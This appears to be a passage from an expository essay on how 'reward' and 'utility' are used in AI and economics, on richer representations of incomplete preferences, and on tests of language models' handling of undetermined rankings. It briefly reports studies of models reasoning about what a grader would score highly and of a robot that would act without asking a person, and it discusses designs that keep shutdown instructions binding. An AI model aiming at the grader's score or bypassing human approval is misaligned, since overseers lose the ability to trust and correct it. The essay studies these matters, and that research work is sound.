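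The different meanings encourage faulty inferences, such as concluding that a system wants a reward because its behaviour can be described as maximizing that reward. We can describe a falling stone as maximizing a reward of 1 for every metre it drops. Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations describe human behaviour in the same way. Since such a description exists for any behaviour, the fact that one exists is not evidence of what anyone wants.

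Better evidence comes from changing the situation. Abel and Ho describe experiments in which a rat learns to find water in a maze and the experimenter then moves the water. A rat that soon stops going to the old place seems to have been pursuing water, while one that keeps going there may be acting out of habit. The same reward function could describe both rats before the move.

### From training to seeking

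Another inference is that a model trained by reward seeks reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, describes a model that can't yet solve mathematics problems but gets part of the reward for putting its answer in a box. The model learns to box its answers, but almost all of them remain wrong. The guide explains that the model will "chase" the reward it can reach.

That is convenient shorthand, but the model in the example need not have reward as an aim. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Boxed answers score higher than unboxed ones, so the model produces more of them, whether or not it represents the score.

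*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, cites the case of a game-playing agent whose designers rewarded it for collecting a coin. It learned to run to the right instead. As long as the coin was at the right-hand end of the level, the agent earned the reward just as an agent pursuing the coin would have, so the difference showed only when the coin was moved. Reward had shaped the agent's behaviour during training, but the agent pursued neither the reward nor the coin.

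Some systems may nevertheless seek reward. The same paper defines a reward-seeker as a model that represents the process that scores its outputs and aims for a good score instead of the behaviour its designers intended. It reports that several leading models, at some stages of training, reasoned explicitly about what the grader would score highly, without any special prompting. This is much better evidence of reward-seeking than the fact that developers trained the models with rewards. It isn't conclusive, because a model could reason about the grader in order to understand an unclear task.

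Philosophers also disagree about what follows from training a system by reward. *Machine learning, functions and goals* argues that such training produces genuine agents, because it is sensitive to what an output helps bring about later. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* adds that systems that look ahead using a model of their environment may even act for reasons. Both claims could be true of an agent whose goal is something other than reward. Schroeder's theory links desire to reward more closely, but even on this theory a hungry person wants food, not the learning signal that food sets off.

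### From choosing to being better off

People sometimes choose by mistake, out of duty or for someone else's sake, as the mother did, so "she chose it" also doesn't imply "she is better off with it". If utility is just a record of choices, anyone who chooses consistently maximizes their utility by definition. People who read "utility" as welfare turn this definition into the claim that consistent people always do what is best for themselves.

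People who compare AI answers may not be thinking of their own benefit either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should follow. Someone might therefore choose a cautious medical answer for the public while preferring a blunt one for themselves.

Economists have good reasons to rely on choices anyway. People usually know their own circumstances better than an observer does, and we may owe their choices respect even when they choose badly. But the first reason only makes choices evidence of welfare, which other evidence can outweigh. The second applies even when a choice leaves someone worse off, so it already separates choice from welfare.

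### One word for goals, intentions and values

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that shape much of their field. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the habit of calling everything a reward has narrowed alignment research in particular. Researchers tend to treat aligning AI with human values as learning a reward function, and they also express goals and intentions as reward functions.

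Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to book a restaurant for dinner with a friend on Friday. The goal is a booking, which the assistant either gets or doesn't. The intention is a partial plan to see the friend on Friday, with some details still open. The value behind it is friendship. If every restaurant is full, the assistant can't achieve the goal, but it could carry out the intention by suggesting dinner at home. If the friend is ill, it might serve the value by suggesting a phone call.

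A reward of 10 for a booking contains none of this. A developer could add rewards for dinner at home and for the phone call, but would first have to work out how dinner and the call relate to the request. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that researchers already have other ways to represent these things, such as logical conditions for goals and partial plans for intentions. Researchers who begin by asking how to learn the reward more accurately are unlikely to consider them.

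The word "reward" can also hide a choice about which human values AI should serve. "Maximize human reward" could mean satisfying people's desires or giving them what their brains' learning signals respond to. Butlin's conference poster, *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, suggests that progress in learning is itself rewarding, so a high-reward life would involve acquiring knowledge and developing abilities. Someone who wants a quiet retirement might not welcome help toward such a life.

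A defender can answer that a flexible formalism doesn't need a single meaning. Real numbers can stand for lengths, prices or temperatures without making arithmetic confused. The theorem about shaping holds whatever the rewards represent. Singh and colleagues regard it as a strength of reinforcement learning that its methods work for rewards from any source, though they add that this leaves questions about the nature of rewards unanswered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves attribute part of the confusion to how flexible reward functions are.

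This is a good defence of the mathematics, and of anyone who states what their numbers represent and keeps to it. It doesn't justify changing what the numbers represent partway through an argument. A developer might show that a score predicts which answers people choose, conclude that a model with a high score gives people what they want, and then advertise the model as good for them. The predictions support only the claim about choices.

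Preferential gaps are mainly a problem for numbers meant to record a person's preferences. An engineer can still give every outcome a number by deciding what the machine should do, and a person's brain could learn from a single reward signal even if the person can't rank two careers.

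## Attempts to represent preferences by something richer than a number

If a single number can't represent everything a person prefers, a richer representation might. It may need to handle a person who has no ranking of two options, who has a ranking but no rate at which they would trade one aim for another, or whose preferences depend on earlier events that the state doesn't record. Most alternatives solve one of these problems, and they usually need more data or more computation.

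### Several utility functions at once

Economists can represent imprecise tastes with a set of utility functions, which records a missing ranking directly. One option ranks at least as high as another only if every function in the set agrees. Robert Aumann studied expected utility without completeness in 1962. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that preferences over lotteries can be represented this way if and only if they satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms other than completeness, with a suitable version of continuity.

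Two functions are enough for the choice between law and music:

| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 | 6 |
| Better-paid law | 10.1 | 6.1 |
| Music | 8 | 9 |

Both functions rank better-paid law above law, but they differ on whether better-paid law is better than music, so the small pay rise doesn't settle the choice. A rise worth more than 3 would, because law would then score higher than music on both functions. The set of functions therefore represents both the gap in the person's preferences and how large a rise would close it.

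A set of utility functions is harder to identify than a single function. If the set contains two functions, adding their average leaves the represented preferences unchanged, because the average ranks one option above another whenever both functions do. Data on preferences therefore can't show whether the person has two functions in mind or three.

Interval utilities are a simpler version that gives each option a lowest and a highest value. Suppose law gets 8 to 12, better-paid law 8.1 to 12.1, and music 7 to 13. If one option beats another only when their intervals don't overlap, better-paid law doesn't even beat law. A better rule requires both ends of the interval to be higher, so the lower and upper ends act as two utility functions. Better-paid law then beats law but not music.

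The vector rewards that Vamplew and colleagues recommend can also leave options unranked, if one option counts as better only if it is at least as good on every aim. But this rule leaves far too many options unranked. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option is better on one aim, so the rule can't rank them, although the choice is obvious.

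Wang concludes that AI agents built to optimise can't recognise hard choices. Agents that add up their aims with fixed weights rank every option, and agents that only discard options that are worse on every aim can't tell a hard choice from an easy one or a tie. A set of utility functions can make these distinctions if each function weighs all the aims, with weights that a reasonable person might use. In an easy choice, such as whether to prevent the Holocaust, all the functions rank the same option first. In a tie, they all give both options the same value, and in a hard choice they disagree. Wang suggests an ensemble, a group of models used together, as a possible remedy, and it would work in much the same way if its members used different weights.

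### When one aim always comes first

Some people would not accept any extra risk of killing someone, whatever the financial gain. They can rank any two plans, first by risk and then by money, but no finite penalty for a death reproduces their ranking. With a penalty of a million points, a machine would still accept an extra risk of 1 in 200,000 for a gain of 10 points. A larger penalty would reduce the risk it accepts, but not to zero.

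In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed how to represent people who satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms except continuity. Each outcome gets a list of utilities, compared as a dictionary compares words, so the second number matters only if the first numbers are equal. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to rewards over time. It adds an axiom under which any chance of a disaster makes a gamble worse than every gamble without one. Two numbers are then enough. The first is minus the probability of disaster, and the second is the expected utility of everything else.

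For example, a drone could fly over a lake with a 0.1% risk of killing someone and an expected payoff of 5, or over a park with a 0.2% risk and an expected payoff of 500. The utilities are $(-0.001, 5)$ and $(-0.002, 500)$, so the drone should fly over the lake.

An agent with lexicographic rewards never needs to randomize, unlike the animal with a risk budget, which did best by flipping a coin. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that some policy with one fixed action in each state is best from every starting point. Their proof assumes that the future counts for less than the present on every aim, but their own equation for disasters gives a later disaster the same weight as an immediate one.

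Lexicographic rewards can represent aims that can't be traded off, but they still rank every pair of options. They also make the second aim nearly irrelevant, since it matters only when plans tie on the first, and two real plans seldom carry exactly the same risk. Some algorithms therefore treat small differences in the first aim as ties. This can bring back preference cycles like those Tversky looked for, where many small differences add up to one that matters. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that aims that can't be traded off may be uncommon in practice.

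The structure is more plausible for rules that designers want a machine to follow without exception. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes it for shutdown instructions, so that no amount of progress on a task could justify ignoring one.

### Conditions, memory and programs

Conditional preference networks record preferences that hold when everything else stays the same. Suppose a diner prefers fish to meat, white wine with fish, red wine with meat, and cake to fruit. These four statements imply that fish with white wine and cake is the best of the eight possible meals. They don't rank fish with white wine and fruit against fish with red wine and cake, because each meal is better in one respect.

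The network is compact and allows missing rankings. Finding the best meal is easy, because one can choose the main course first, then the wine and the dessert. Comparing two meals can be much harder when there are many features, because getting from one to the other may take a long chain of single changes.

Other representations add memory, so that reward can depend on what has already happened. Suppose a robot has to fetch coffee and bring it to an office without ever knocking over a plant. A reward machine for this task has four states: no coffee yet, carrying coffee, finished and failed. The robot gets a reward when it moves from carrying coffee to finished. In a building with 100 locations, the robot has at most 400 combinations of location and machine state to learn about.

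Temporal logic expresses the same task as a formula:

$$F(\text{coffee} \wedge F\,\text{office}) \wedge G\,\neg\text{broken plant}.$$

Here $F$ means "at some point from now on" and $G$ means "always". The robot must have the coffee at some point, reach the office after that, and never break a plant. A plain formula is either true or false of a course of events, so it can't express that late coffee is better than none unless the designer adds a score.

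Guy Davidson and colleagues write goals as programs that calculate a score. For example, a program for a game could give one point for each ball that lands in a bin, but only if the player threw it from behind the bed and it bounced off the wall first. Such programs are a natural way to describe goals that people invent for themselves. Like reward machines, they can keep track of earlier events, but both usually still produce a single number, so they rank every option against every other.

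### What people mean when they don't choose

To fit a representation that leaves some options unranked, researchers need data on when people can't choose. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, drinking habits and number of young dependents. Sixty people had to choose a patient, while 62 others could flip a coin instead.

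People who had to choose picked the more popular patient 83% of the time. Among people who could flip a coin instead, the figure was 89% with the flips left out and 77% with each flip counted as half a vote for each patient. Neither figure matches the forced choices, so developers can't assume that people who decline to choose would otherwise have picked at random.

McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models to answers from 106 people who had flipped a coin at least once in a larger survey. A model in which people choose a patient only if that patient is better on every feature was not the best model for anyone. A model with a single utility function and a threshold, in which people hesitate when the difference in utility is small, was the best for 29 people. A model in which people hesitate when both patients have a high utility was the best for another 22.

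This is evidence against the strictest rule for vector rewards and some support for a single scale. The researchers didn't test a set of utility functions that each weigh all the features, so the result doesn't count against that approach. People may also have flipped a coin because they thought it was fairer. When one patient had three drinks a week and the other four, people who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most people who could flip a coin did so. They may have thought that one drink a week shouldn't decide who gets a kidney.

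Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, separate indifference from conflict by calculating two quantities. If $d_j$ is the first option's advantage on priority $j$ and $w_j$ is the importance of that priority, then

$$\text{net} = \sum_j w_j d_j, \qquad \text{total} = \sum_j w_j |d_j|.$$

A person is indifferent when the total is small, and conflicted when the total is large but the net is small by comparison. Suppose two priorities each have a weight of 0.5. If the advantages are 0.8 and −0.7, the net is 0.05 and the total is 0.75, so the person is conflicted. If both advantages are 0.05, the net and the total are both 0.05, so the person is indifferent. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the net, so it treats the two cases the same.

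Flanigan and Si simulated people with five priorities and tried to learn how important each one was. When the simulated people had to choose despite being undecided, the errors in the learned weights were 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. The resulting loss averaged at most 2.6% of the difference between the best and worst options, but in the worst cases it was 17% to 39% of the largest possible difference.

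Allowing undecided answers also made learning faster. In one setting, a learner that used them had an error of 0.014 after 100 questions, on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.34 for a learner that discarded them and 0.16 for one whose simulated people always chose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. An undecided answer is informative because it shows that the priorities nearly balance. Offering separate answers for "indifferent" and "conflicted" barely changed the speed.

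The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise, whereas real people might say they are undecided to avoid effort. The learning algorithm also chose which questions to ask, which may have increased the benefit. The final rule that Flanigan and Si learn still chooses the option with the highest weighted sum, so undecided answers in these simulations improve the data for finding a single ranking rather than replace that ranking.

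Some preferences don't show up at all when people compare two individual cases. Suppose someone wants kidneys to go to men and women in equal numbers. Whether the next kidney should go to a man depends on who received the others, which a question about two patients leaves out. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases can't reveal the most extreme preferences of this kind, however many questions people answer. They suggest first asking people to describe their priorities in words, then using comparisons to learn how much weight each priority gets.

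Forced choices can also make a consistent person look careless. Benavoli and colleagues model someone with two utility functions who settles conflicts between them by taking a weighted average, with weights that vary a little from one choice to the next. Suppose the mean weight is one half, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If law is better than music by 5 on one function and worse by 4 on the other, the average favours law by 0.5, and the person picks law about 71% of the time. If law is better by 0.5 on both functions, the average is the same but the person always picks law. An observer who assumes a single utility function will mistake the roughly 29% of choices that go to music in the first case for errors, when they result from the conflict between the two functions.

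Benavoli and colleagues model a robot deciding whether to accept human supervision. It can act at once, do nothing, or let a person approve or reject its plan. If the robot is certain about what the person wants and thinks the person makes mistakes, it does better by acting without asking. They therefore argue that people should be able to answer that they can't compare two options. They prove that when a person is rational and can give this answer, the robot can do no better than to let them decide.

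This guarantee still allows the robot to act when the person can't compare the plan with doing nothing, because neither acting nor asking then beats the other. A robot that has a single utility function but tracks its uncertainty can also have good reason to ask. In 1,000 simulations of that kind, a robot that used only its best estimate never asked, while three that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. The simulations show the value of tracking uncertainty, but they don't test the option to say "cannot compare".

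### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

The representations so far describe a person's ranking of options, but not how the person arrives at it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling that process in three stages. Suppose someone is wondering whether to tell a friend that the friend's novel is bad.

1. Evaluate. A separate procedure judges the options by each value. Telling the truth is more honest, and staying silent is kinder.
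2. Commensurate. The person weighs the values against each other where they can, in a way that depends on the situation. If the friend is about to give up a job to write, honesty may matter more. If the friend is seriously ill, kindness may. In other situations, the person may have no ranking.
3. Decide. The person chooses an action using whatever ranking the second stage has produced, even if it is incomplete.

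Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim that people go through all three stages every time, since habits can store the results of earlier decisions. They also explain how existing methods fit the scheme. For example, a vector reward can supply the evaluations, which the second stage can turn into a lexicographic order or a limit on one of the values.

They present this as a proposal and don't test it. Some laboratory evidence fits the proposal. People said they couldn't compare some of the apartments they were shown, as we would expect if the second stage sometimes produces no ranking. But theories without these stages could explain the same answers. Researchers could run a stronger test by asking people how honest and how kind each action is in several situations. If those judgements stay the same while people's choices change, the change probably comes from how people weigh honesty and kindness.

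More stages also allow more explanations of the same choice. A person who says nothing about the novel may think silence is much kinder, care more about kindness than honesty, or have no ranking and stay silent by default. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that choices alone may not reveal people's values. They suggest also using language models, which have learned from text how people use words such as "helpful", as part of a more structured model of human thought.

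### Acting on an incomplete ranking

An agent must act even when its ranking is incomplete. If it settles every unclear case by the same formula, it behaves as if its ranking were complete. Self-driving cars often choose a path by adding up weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Wang notes that engineers set the weights by testing how well the car drives, and that nobody claims the weights are a defensible ethical judgement.

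Bertsimas and colleagues handled this better in a study of liver transplants that Wang describes. They simulated hundreds of allocation policies and recorded deaths, regional differences in access and transport distance for each. They ruled out policies that were worse than another on every measure and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. The policy they choose still produces a single ranking of patients for each organ, but they choose it knowing how it compares with the alternatives on deaths, access and distance.

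A default rule avoids a hidden ranking. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the person rejects a plan unless it is better than doing nothing. A lawyer therefore stays in law and a musician stays in music if neither career is better. No single ranking of the careers explains both choices unless it depends on where the person started. But the rule favours the status quo, so it doesn't suit cases where doing nothing is worse than every alternative. If a patient needs one of two treatments that the doctor can't rank, picking either is better than waiting. Picking between options that can't be ranked can add up to a loss over a series of trades, but Thornley's rule about rejected options guards against that.

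*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) shows that looking more closely at the options sometimes removes the conflict. Suppose telling the friend about the novel scores 8 for honesty and 3.5 for kindness, while silence scores 2 and 6, so neither option is better on both values. The 3.5 may be an average of telling the friend bluntly, which scores 0 for kindness, and telling them gently, which scores 7. If both ways are equally honest, telling them gently is better than silence on both values, and the person doesn't have to weigh honesty against kindness. This helps only when such an option exists, and there may be none in the choice between law and music.

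Wang argues that people can also resolve a hard choice by deliberating until they form a preference, whereas an AI agent could only pick arbitrarily unless it were free to change its own objectives, and so to decide what to care about. The agent could ask a person instead, but a self-driving car that must choose a path in a fraction of a second can't wait for an answer.

### Can AI systems recognise a missing ranking?

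Language models could handle incomplete preferences without any special representation, since they can answer that a choice is unclear. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave several models the kind of kidney decisions that McElfresh and colleagues had given people. The models rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose a coin flip. Further training on a small number of human decisions made them express indecision more often, though not in the same cases as people.

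The models' forced choices also varied less than people's. In 14 scenarios, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2% and 6% for the models. This is weaker evidence, because the human answers came from many people who may each have been sure, while each model answered the same questions 60 times.

In *How Elicitation Protocols Shape the Stated-Revealed Preference Gap in Language Models*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare pairs of values such as truthfulness and privacy. When the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends", they did so between 48% and 100% of the time. Excluding these neutral answers improved how well the models' stated values predicted their forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When the models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas,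 the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, partly because few decisive answers remained.

"Depends" is often the right answer to an abstract question about truthfulness and privacy, so a high rate of neutral answers doesn't show that a model can detect when a ranking is missing. A better test mixes questions that have an answer with questions that don't. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) ran such a test on GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Newer models have since replaced all four. The paper gave the models descriptions of someone's preferences and asked what followed from them.

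Suppose a person ranks four fruits in the order apple, banana, cherry, date. This ranking doesn't determine whether they would rather have an apple and a date or a banana and a cherry. On questions like this, all four models almost always chose the bundle with the single best item, usually without mentioning that they were making an assumption. They did so even when that bundle had only one item and the other had 20. Across all types of question, the models did much worse when the preferences didn't determine the answer, and in several settings they were almost never right.

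The models also made the opposite mistake. When given only some of the comparisons between items, GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b often answered that two items were incomparable although a chain of comparisons connected them. Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped Gemini recognise missing rankings but led Claude to choose that answer even when a ranking existed.

These questions test whether a model notices that information is missing, which is not quite the same as recognising a preferential gap. The person with the four fruits may well have a favourite bundle that nobody has asked about. But an assistant that fills in missing answers will also fill in preferences the person doesn't have. Letting the models write and run code removed the errors that came from long lists but didn't help with the bundles. The models built the best-item rule into their programs and got every unsettled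 comparison wrong.
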